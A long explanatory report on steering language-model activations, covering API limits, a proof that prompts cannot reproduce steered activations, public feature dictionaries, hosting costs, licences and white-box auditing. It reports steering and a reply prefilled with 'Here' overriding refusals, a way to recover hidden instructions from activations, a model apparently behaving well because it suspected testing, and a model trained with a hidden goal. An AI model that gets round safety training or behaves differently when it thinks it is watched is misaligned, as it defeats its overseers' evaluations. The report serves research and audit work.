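An API that returns text gives the user one token per forward pass. Some APIs also return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but an activation in the 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers at every layer. A user might learn more by combining many requests. Even then, the probabilities depend directly only on the last layer's output, while developers usually steer at a middle layer.

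Even with a perfect steering vector, an API user cannot add it to the model's activations during the forward pass, because the API takes the request before the first layer runs and returns the reply after the last layer has finished.

### What commercial APIs accept and return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* is the reference for one of the company's main ways of requesting text. It lists dozens of settings, none of which reads or changes an activation. The table shows where the most relevant controls act and who could use them in late 2026.

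| Control | Where it acts | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Determines the embeddings that enter the first layer | All models |
| Fine-tuning | Changes the layers' parameters before any request | OpenAI: some existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Reasoning effort | Changes how much the model writes before answering, and so the number of forward passes | Many reasoning models |
| Token bias | Adds a number to the scores of chosen tokens after the last layer | Some OpenAI models |
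| Temperature and top-p | Change how randomly the software picks from the probabilities | Some OpenAI models, but not the newest Claude models |
| Token probabilities | Report the likeliest tokens without changing anything | Some OpenAI models |

Fine-tuning is the only one that changes the layers themselves, and the user can't see or choose the resulting activations.

Many of these settings no longer work on the strongest models. OpenAI warns that support differs between models, especially for the newer reasoning models. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial list from March 2026, lists temperature, token probabilities and token biases as settings that OpenAI's reasoning models reject. LiteLLM, which forwards requests to many providers, advises users to leave temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects it.

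Anthropic offers fewer controls. Its own programming library has no request settings for token probabilities or token biases, and models released after Claude Opus 4.6 don't support top-p. According to LiteLLM, Claude Fable 5.1 also returns an error if the user changes the temperature or prefills the reply by supplying its opening words. Users can no longer force that model to call a tool either, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. API users are therefore also losing controls over what goes into and comes out of the forward pass.

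### Can a prompt produce the same activations?

If some prompt produced the same activations as steering, an API user could in principle use that prompt to get the same effects. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether such a prompt exists. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. Here the function maps prompts to activations, so if it were surjective, some prompt would produce any activations that steering creates.

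They define steering as adding the same vector at every token:

$$h'_i = F(h'_{<i},\, s_i) + \alpha v$$

$F$ is the part of the model that computes the activation for token $s_i$ from that token and the earlier activations, which steering has already changed.

Steering is very unlikely to produce an activation that some prompt also produces. Suppose each activation were a single number, and the model's prompts produced the values 0, 1, 2.5 and 4. Adding 0.37 to each gives 0.37, 1.37, 2.87 and 4.37, none of which any prompt produces. A real model accepts vastly more prompts, but still a finite number, and their activations are spread through a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a random vector to one of these activations has zero probability of giving exactly another.

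Steering vectors aren't random, though. If a developer subtracts one prompt's activation from another's, say 1 − 0, adding the result to the first prompt's activation gives exactly the second's. Averaging over groups of prompts normally prevents such a match. With the groups {1, 4} and {0, 2.5}, the averages differ by 1.25, and adding 1.25 to any of the four values gives none of the others. Mishra and colleagues prove that difference-in-means vectors almost surely produce no match if each group has at least two prompts, with some variety in length and wording. They also consider a vector designed to produce a match at one token. In that case, the steered activations almost surely diverge from the matching prompt's at the next token.

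The proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation, as a function of the model's parameters $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h_k(\Theta) - h'_i(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set so small that randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of landing in it. The researchers therefore only need to construct one set of parameters for which the distance isn't zero, and they do this for each way in which two prompts can differ. To extend the result from a randomly initialised model to a trained one, they rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations and that ordinary training preserves this.

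The result assumes that the model uses smooth functions such as GELU inside its layers, starts from random parameters and trains for a finite number of steps. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. It includes no separate theorem for SAE directions, but the counting argument suggests that they would usually miss too, except when an intervention changes nothing, such as clamping an inactive feature to zero.

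An exact match is a very strict standard. The theorem applies equally to a push so weak that it never changes a word of the output, so we can infer little about behaviour from it alone. It would be more useful to measure how close a prompt can come to an exact match, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

### Different activations, similar output

Their experiments give a rough idea of the distance. They used three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and two steering vectors, with ten test prompts each. One vector stops a model refusing harmful requests, and the other gives it an "evil" persona. A search algorithm called SipIt tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved on to the next position.

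The search recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. Taking the closest token at each position instead usually returned the original prompt, which produced the normal, unsteered reply. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with 4-bit parameters gave similar results, so rounding the parameters didn't make it easy to find a prompt that matched the steered activations.

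SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, the team placed as many as 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, the team showed the same model a reply generated under steering and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

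The copying test shows that the theorem implies little about output. Many activations lead to the same next token. In the two-dimensional model from the first section, the Chinese word's score is the first number in the activation, and the English word's score is twice the second. The steered activation (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and 2, while (2, 1.5) gives 2 and 3. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the Chinese word has a probability of 27% in both cases. A prompt that led to (2, 1.5) would therefore produce the same next-token probabilities as steering to (1, 1).

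Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a very simple text-based method, which makes the model begin its reply with the word "Here". The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that the models didn't refuse:

| Model | Normal | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
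| Llama 3 8B with extra safety training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The team detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as apologies, so these figures don't show how harmful the replies were. For the two ordinary Llama models, one word had nearly as much effect as steering. The extra safety training given to the model in the last row blocked the text-based method but not steering. The researchers conclude that success with steering doesn't prove that a prompt could cause the same failure. But an API-only model isn't necessarily safe when no prompt matches the steering, since a different prompt may lead to the same behaviour in another way.

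### Prompting and choosing among replies

Prompting is the obvious substitute, and it scored higher than steering on AxBench. It works on every model, requires only extra tokens and can combine several requests in a sentence. The model can also use the rest of the conversation to interpret the instruction, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes in the same direction regardless of the text.

A prompt's strength is harder to adjust than that of a steering vector, which a developer can multiply by 1.1 or 1.2. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* uses conciseness as an example. Its customers could shorten replies gradually by turning up a feature instead of rewording the prompt each time. Goodfire was selling steering when it made this argument, and providers can build some adjustable settings themselves. OpenAI has a verbosity setting with three levels, though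 users can't create a similar setting for a trait of their own.

Prompting doesn't reliably prevent some faults. A user whose model occasionally switches into Chinese may already have told it to answer in English. They can generate several replies and discard the bad ones. OpenAI lets users request up to 128 replies at once on this API and charges for all of them. If 5% of replies contained an unwanted switch, and the errors were independent, two replies would both be faulty 0.25% of the time. Generating two replies roughly doubles the cost of the output, and it helps only if the model already gets the answer right some of the time and the user can recognise a good reply.

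### Fine-tuning by the provider

With provider-run fine-tuning, the user uploads examples and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. Fine-tuning can teach the model a consistent style or format without a long prompt. It can also add knowledge, which steering can't do because steering only uses what the model already represents.

Fine-tuning is less flexible than steering because a developer can change the steering strength between requests, but making a fine-tune stronger or weaker takes another training run. The user specifies only the examples, so the model may also learn something unintended from them, much as a steering vector picks up every difference between two groups of texts.

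OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, the company also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Tessl, a software company, links the decision to fine-tuning being less necessary with newer models.

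The choice of models was already narrow. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user says they could train only versions of GPT-4.1 on examples and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest version of GPT-4.1 for shutdown in October 2026. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models for its own customers, has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for customers already using it. All of these models are well behind the current ones, so developers who want to tailor a leading OpenAI model mostly have to rely on prompting.

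### Biasing the output tokens

Of the options available through an API, a token bias is mathematically closest to steering, because it adds a number to a value the model has computed, the token's logit. A bias of $b$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$. OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100 for each token, and the extremes effectively ban or force the token.

In the two-dimensional model, the first example had scores of 3 for the Chinese word and 2 for the English one, giving the Chinese word a probability of 73%. A bias of −2 on the Chinese word changes the scores to 1 and 2, and the probability falls to 27%. Adding −2 times the Chinese direction after the last layer had exactly the same effect. In a real model, let $W$ be the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. Apart from a rescaling step before that matrix, steering after the last layer changes the scores by

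$$\Delta = \alpha\, W d$$

A user who knew $W$ and $d$ could imitate the push by giving each token the matching bias. Qwen's researchers reduced unwanted switches into Chinese by subtracting a feature at the final layer, so a bias against Chinese tokens might achieve something similar. But they subtracted it only at the token just before a switch, whereas an API applies the same bias throughout the reply, which would also block a Chinese quotation the user had asked for.

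Steering in a middle layer has no such equivalent. The later layers combine the change with the rest of the text, so the same change may raise the score of one word in one sentence and a different word in the next. Biases also act on tokens rather than meanings. A user can discourage the word "bridge", but no short list of tokens captures a formal style. When a bias blocks the word the model would have written, the software picks another, which affects the model's computation only in the next forward pass, when that word becomes part of the input.

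### Studying an open model instead

An API user can also train or download a dictionary for an open-weight model and experiment on that model. This can show which examples separate two behaviours, which instructions activate a feature, or which side effects to look for. These findings are hypotheses about the closed model, which the user then needs to test through its API.

The direction itself can't move across. Besides the lack of anywhere to put it, the two models use different coordinates, and translating between them requires activations from both. A linear map $M$ from the open model to the closed one would have to minimise

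$$\sum_t \lVert h_t^{\text{closed}} - M\, h_t^{\text{open}} \rVert^2$$

over many passages of text. The user can compute $h^{\text{open}}$ but never receives $h^{\text{closed}}$, so there is nothing to fit $M$ to. Identical text, or even identical token probabilities, wouldn't solve the problem, because rotating a model's internal coordinates leaves both unchanged.

An API user can get some of the effect through the prompt instead. The user can steer the open model, collect replies that show the desired style, and put them in the closed model's prompt as examples. Mishra and colleagues did something similar by giving steered replies to an unsteered model as examples, and its behaviour changed when there were enough of them. However, the replies came from the same small model, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works between different models. Steering may also introduce mistakes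 into the examples, which the closed model could imitate.

### What a provider would have to offer

Remote steering doesn't require giving users the model's parameters or even the dictionary. The provider can keep both on its own machines and accept a list of changes with each request. Goodfire built a service like this, called Ember, for two of Meta's open-weight models. Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows the main parts:

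- **Finding features:** users could search the labels, compare two sets of texts, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let the software choose.
- **Reading features:** they could submit a conversation and see which features were active, including at individual tokens.
- **Setting features:** they could choose strengths and save them as a small file, which they sent along with an ordinary chat request.
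- **Adding conditions:** they could change one feature only when another was active. In one example, the model became funnier when it was talking like a pirate.

Returning feature strengths takes much less data than returning whole activations. For a 500-token reply from the 8-billion-parameter model, the activations at one layer take up about 4 megabytes, compared with about 2 kilobytes for the text. If 50 features are active on each token, and each needs 8 bytes for its index and strength, the feature data takes up 200 kilobytes. Users could then steer with the provider's features, but they couldn't train their own dictionary or compute their own difference-in-means vectors.

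### Why a provider might decline

Computation is a weak reason for a provider to refuse steering if customers only add saved directions. Reading features takes more computation, and Ko and colleagues, who made the vLLM Hook plug-in, warn that reading or changing too many internal states can seriously slow an inference engine and advise developers to keep such changes to a minimum. The provider would also have to train, label and test new dictionaries as its models changed.

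Users might also be unhappy with the results. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet and found, as Mishra and colleagues note, that a feature apparently related to one bias could substantially shift another. A provider selling the feature under its label would have to explain such side effects to customers.

A stronger reason to withhold raw activations is to protect the model and its instructions. A competitor trying to copy the model could train on thousands of numbers per token, which are a much more detailed target than the text. Activations can also reveal the input, since SipIt recovered whole prompts from them. If a provider returned the activations for its hidden instructions, a user could in principle recover each token by submitting candidates and comparing their activations with the ones returned. This could take over 100,000 requests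 per token, but withholding those activations prevents it.

Misuse is probably the most serious concern. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, steering overcame refusals in 91% of cases even on the model whose extra safety training had completely stopped the text-based method. A provider that accepted arbitrary steering vectors would give every customer a way around that training. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content, filtered inputs and outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features. Removing features helps only if users can steer with nothing but the approved ones, and harmless-looking features may still weaken a refusal in combination.

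### Services that have offered steering

Anthropic has gone further than other makers of closed models in letting outsiders try steering. *Golden Gate Claude* was online for only 24 hours. The company also invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API, which would let them adjust a selection of Claude's features. The sign-up terms prohibited production use and attempts to bypass Claude's safety training, and they allowed Anthropic to monitor requests and withdraw access at any time. Anthropic's current programming library has no request setting for steering.

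Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. It named the Japanese technology company Rakuten and the safety organisation Apollo Research among the early users. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its older posts saying that it had deprecated the SAE interface and API. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a third-party profile, the company is moving its interpretability tools into a platform called Silico.

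Neuronpedia still runs a steering service for a selection of open-weight models, so users don't need a GPU. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a website and an API where users choose features and strengths and receive the normal and steered replies together. Users can also upload their own vectors, and Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* includes a function that returns the direction of any SAE feature. The limit of 240 steering requests per hour is enough for experiments but far too low for a product with many customers.

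A company that serves open-weight models could let customers send steering settings over a network, because the version of vLLM Hook that Ko and colleagues released in November 2026 works with vLLM's standard server. The company would still have to install the plug-in and choose which layers and vectors to allow.

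## Which current models can outsiders steer, and on what terms?

Outsiders can steer any model whose weights they can download and run, but they have far fewer dictionaries to choose from than models. Public suites with a dictionary for every layer cover models of up to about 35 billion parameters. The largest open models have at most two public dictionaries each, and developers offer the strongest models only through APIs.

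| Model | Public weights | Parameters | Public dictionary | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Yes | Up to 27 billion | Gemma Scope 2 | All |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 31 billion | Two sets from independent researchers | One in one set, all 60 in the other |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (seven models) | Yes | 1.7 to 35 billion | Qwen-Scope | All |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 70 billion | One SAE from Goodfire | 1 of 80 |
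| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 671 billion | Two SAEs from Goodfire | At most 2 of 61 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | About 1 trillion | None known (Goodfire trained one for its own use) | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | 1 trillion | None known | – |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | Yes | 2.4 trillion | None known | – |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 2.8 trillion | None known | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Qwen4-Max | No | Undisclosed | None | – |

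The two largest suites come from the companies that made the models. Google DeepMind's suite covers both base and chat models. *Qwen-Scope* reports that Alibaba trained six of its seven sets on base models and the seventh on a chat version of Qwen3.5-27B. Someone who wants to steer the chat version of Qwen3-8B therefore has to check whether the base model's dictionary still fits.

Independent researchers have released dictionaries for Google's newer Gemma 4. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers one with about 131,000 features for layer 30 of the 31-billion-parameter version. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers every layer with 43,008 features each, but labels only 50 per layer. Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and for Olmo 3 32B.

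Complete suites of dictionaries are available only for models up to about the size that fits on one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB, and many research GPUs have 80 GB of memory. Developers probably stop near this size because they can collect activations without splitting the model across several GPUs. For Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't fit, Goodfire published a dictionary for layer 50 only.

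### Steering a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model

The two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 are the main public evidence about steering a very large reasoning model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes one trained on general reasoning and another on mathematics. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published the texts that activate each feature most strongly. People can use these texts to study the features without running the model, but they can't test what the features do unless they run it.

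Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a model's reply, but steering R1 from the start of its reasoning failed. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt.

When Goodfire increased the steering strength on some features, R1 went back to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Strengthening a feature too much normally makes a model fixate on one subject and then lose coherence. Goodfire's examples include a feature for answering quickly and one for division, which it strengthened while R1 was multiplying 1,024 by 2. The company's working hypothesis is that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects course, as it does when an argument isn't working out.

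Goodfire hasn't studied either effect systematically, and a few examples from one model can't show that reasoning models in general resist steering. But the examples suggest that a developer can't reuse the timing and strength that worked on an ordinary chat model.

### How far the open models trail

By a recent measurement, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open models on December 3, 2026, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them:

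| Model | Score | When a closed model first reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 337 | 93 days earlier |
| Amazon Ergo (open) | 323 | 177 days earlier |

Both open models are very new. Moonshot AI published the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and Amazon published Ergo's on December 1. Their lag behind closed models could be longer than the release dates indicate, because companies may have had equally capable models in private before releasing any.

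Other measurements show similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone.

Those figures describe the largest open models, which have no public dictionaries. Models with complete suites of dictionaries are further behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 Mozilla report that compared models by the hardware they need. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points below. A researcher working with Gemma 3 or Qwen3.5 is therefore studying a considerably weaker model than most people use.

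Some companies are also keeping more of their best models closed. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026, and it is available only through an API, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta, whose Llama models are used in much of the research on steering, released its newer Muse Spark as a closed model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

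Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few can run it. The files take up 1.56 TB, even though Moonshot stores most of the parameters in about four bits each. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up 5.6 TB.

All of this has to fit in GPU memory, along with the working data for each conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the minimum as one machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or 16 of the older B200s. The model barely fits on the eight B300s, which have about 2.3 TB of memory in total. Eight B200s have only about 1.4 TB, which is too little for the parameters alone.

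Kimi-K3 can also run on older GPUs. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working installation across two machines. The parameters take up 103 GB of each GPU's 141 GB, leaving 38 GB free. The user got the model running with SGLang after vLLM's version hit a memory bug while loading the parameters.

At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 16 GPUs cost about $1,150 a day or $35,000 a month. A university group could afford a few days to compute and test steering vectors, if someone there knows how to split a model across two machines. Keeping the model available for a year would cost over $400,000. Serving many customers takes even more hardware; the configuration in Mozilla's report lists at least 64 accelerators.

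The lack of a public dictionary for Kimi K3 probably has more to do with engineering than with the price of GPU time. The model uses 104 billion parameters on each token (Digital Trends, *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*), just over three times as many as Kimi K2. If Goodfire's harvesting software ran as efficiently on it, collecting 3 billion activations from one layer would cost about $5,000. A full suite would need 93 dictionaries, one for each layer that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts in the released configuration.

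### A model without an ordinary residual stream

Kimi K3 also raises the question of where to attach a dictionary, because it replaces the usual residual stream with a design called Attention Residuals. It groups its layers into blocks, keeps a separate vector for each block, and lets every attention or feed-forward part choose how much to draw from each one. As vLLM describes it, there are at most nine vectors to choose from: eight from earlier blocks and one for the current block. The input to part $\ell$ is

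$$x_\ell = \sum_j w_{\ell j}\, b_j$$

where $b_j$ is the vector for block $j$. The weights $w_{\ell j}$ are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the text.

If a developer adds $\alpha d$ to the vector for block 3 in an ordinary model, every later layer receives all of it. Here, a part of the model that gives block 3 a weight of 0.5 receives $0.5\alpha d$, and one that gives it a weight of 0.05 receives $0.05\alpha d$. The addition also changes $b_3$, which can change the weights. The same $\alpha d$ could therefore have a strong effect in one sentence and almost none in another.

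The developer could instead add the direction to the combined input $x_\ell$ at every later part of the model. This would make the effect more even but require many interventions instead of one. A dictionary trained on $x_\ell$ at one point might still find useful features, since $x_\ell$ is an ordinary vector. It is not yet known whether steering with those features works as well as it does in other models.

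### Licences

Kimi K3's licence is stricter than Kimi K2's, which was close to the permissive MIT licence and required only very large businesses to display the model's name. The main new condition, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies to companies that sell access to models as a service. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over 12 consecutive months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, notes that nearly every cloud platform reselling models exceeds that amount.

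The definition of such a service matters for steering. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, it covers giving third parties access to the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes finished products that have the model built into particular features, as well as services that merely relay requests to another host. The practical results are probably as follows:

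| Use of Kimi K3 | Separate agreement needed? |
|---|---|
| A university steers the model for research | No |
| A company builds a writing app that steers the model behind the scenes | Probably not |
| A small start-up sells an API with adjustable features | Not until revenue passes $20 million |
| A large cloud provider sells the same API | Yes |

The third and fourth rows describe services like Goodfire's former Ember API. A large provider that wanted to offer such a service for Kimi K3 would have to negotiate with Moonshot first.

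@IT reports that Alibaba licenses the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. The models that are easiest to run therefore tend to have the loosest terms.

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that a company can release a model's weights without disclosing the training data or development history. Steering doesn't require either, but someone trying to find out why a feature exists would want both.

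### Shared research services

Researchers who can't run a large model themselves can sometimes use someone else's copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research project based at Northeastern University, keeps large open models running on shared GPUs. Its users write their experiments with NNsight, a programming library NDIF develops.

The researcher's code specifies which activations to read and what to change. NNsight sends those instructions to NDIF, which carries them out during the model's forward pass and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Someone with a laptop can compute a steering vector, apply it at a middle layer and collect the steered text. Users have more freedom than they had with Ember, because they can read raw activations and add any vector, including one from a dictionary they trained themselves.

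Neuronpedia offers a simpler route, with ready-made features and a website. Neuronpedia reports that it now uses NNsight to run several of its models, including gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. According to its fall update, the Llama model was the largest the site had supported at the time it was added.

These services still have to pay for GPUs, so they can't host every model. Neuronpedia, for example, publishes pages for Chanin's Gemma 4 features but hasn't turned on the model, so visitors can browse the features but can't steer with them. Kimi K3 would occupy 8 to 16 GPUs even when nobody was using it. A research service would have to weigh hosting it against hosting several smaller models that already have dictionaries.

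### What developers do with dictionaries of their own models

Developers have the access that outsiders lack, and some use it to investigate their models before release. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one such investigation. The model sometimes said it was probably being tested, so it may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Researchers compared SAE features at different points in training and found that some related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger. They then suppressed internal representations connected with recognising tests, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. An outsider with only API access could ask the model whether it suspected a test, but couldn't suppress those representations and run the test again.

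OpenAI used a dictionary to explain a failure in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied models that became harmful in many situations after training on bad answers in one narrow area. They compared feature strengths before and after that training and found a feature associated with toxic characters in text. Adding the feature's direction to the original model produced similar harmful behaviour, and subtracting it from the retrained model reduced that behaviour.

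Alibaba's Qwen team has used dictionaries to change how it trains models. During supervised fine-tuning, it added a penalty for activating unwanted language features, so that the model would learn to avoid switching languages. For reinforcement learning, the team wanted to train against endless repetition, but the model rarely produced it on its own. The team therefore turned up repetition features to generate faulty answers, and used them as examples of what to avoid. Imprecise steering matters less here than in replies to customers, because the steered text only has to contain the intended fault.

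The team also used features to compare benchmarks. It recorded which features each test question activated and used the combined set as a rough indication of what the benchmark measures. If a few questions activate nearly all the features in the set, the other questions may add little. Two benchmarks that activate largely the same features may measure similar abilities. Outsiders could repeat this for Qwen models because Alibaba published the dictionaries, but they can't for Claude or GPT.

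### The case for giving auditors more than an API

These examples help explain why some researchers want outside auditors to have access to model internals. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also work with the model's parameters, activations and gradients (measures of how a small change to one number would affect the output). Casper and colleagues also argue for access to documentation, training data and other information about how a company built the model.

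Part of the argument is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so a model that passes may still fail on one that nobody tried. Gradients can guide the auditor toward inputs that cause failures, and activations can show that a model represents something it doesn't mention in its answer.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) points out that Casper and colleagues don't give a concrete procedure for such an audit, and supplies one based on steering. Suppose a bank uses a language model to rate loan applicants as good or bad risks, and the ratings shouldn't depend on gender. The usual black-box test swaps words such as "he" and "she" and checks whether the rating changes. But the model might infer gender from other details, such as an occupation, and the test would miss that.

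Cyberey and colleagues instead remove explicit gender markers from the application and change the model's internal representation of gender. If $\hat{v}$ is a gender direction of length 1, $v$ is the same direction scaled for that model, and $\rho$ is how far the activation $h$ already extends along $\hat{v}$, the new activation is

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

The expression in brackets moves every application to the same neutral point along the gender direction. The auditor then varies $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 and records how the rating changes. For example, if $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0) and $v$ is (2, 0), an application at (3, 1) first moves to (0, 1), then to (−2, 1) when $\lambda$ is −1 and (2, 1) when $\lambda$ is 1. Adding a fixed vector without the neutral step would leave applications at different points along the gender direction, making the results harder to compare.

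The researchers tested this on simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. The method consistently showed that the models depended on protected characteristics, even when the black-box test suggested little or no bias.

Mishra and colleagues' theorem suggests that steering usually puts a model in a state that no real application would produce. A bias that appears only in such a state might never affect an applicant. Cyberey and colleagues checked this by rewriting the inputs in a different way, and found bias that their original black-box test had missed. This supports the steering method, and white-box access helped reveal that the first test was inadequate. But the result also shows that a better black-box test can catch some of the same problems.

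In an Anthropic experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only exchange text with it didn't. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the activations or dictionary contributed.

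### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring deeper access. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when they can't find qualified ones. Evaluators must have adequate access for their work, which leaves open when an evaluation requires access to a model's activations.

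California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give those third parties a right to read or change activations.

Some evaluators have received more access than ordinary customers. For a 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to the model's reasoning text and some background information about it. Reasoning text can reveal a great deal, but it is still model output, so METR couldn't have used it to train a dictionary or steer a middle layer.

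### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and large numbers of activations could help a competitor copy it. However, an auditor can work with a model's internals without taking a copy of it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on machines that the developer controls, either through a restricted interface or at the developer's premises. NDIF already demonstrates the technical part, since its users can change a model's activations without downloading the model.

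The loan audit needs activations while it is running, but its main result is an average sensitivity score for each concept. The developer could also let the auditor take the scores and keep the activations on its own machines. This protects the model much better than an API that returns raw activations to every customer, because the developer knows who the auditor is and can inspect the results before releasing them.

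Trade secrets are harder to protect with technology alone. An auditor who attaches a hook to a model will learn how many layers it has and how long its activations are, and may see the company's internal tools. A confidentiality agreement can stop the auditor from telling competitors, but it could also stop them from telling the public about a serious fault. The company and the auditor therefore have to agree in advance on what the auditor may publish.

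An audit that relies on steering vectors costs far less than one that needs a new dictionary. A developer that already uses steering to test its own models has most of the necessary software, but it would still have to set aside hardware and staff, possibly in the busy weeks before a release.

A developer who supervises an audit can see which tests the auditor runs. Cyberey and colleagues warn that companies may train models to pass tests they expect without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor can reduce this risk by bringing new test cases and choosing some of the concepts on the day of the audit. The auditor also needs to confirm that the model on the supervised machine is the one customers use, for example by checking that both give the same answers to a set of prompts. That check can't rule out small differences, especially if the public version adds hidden instructions or filters.
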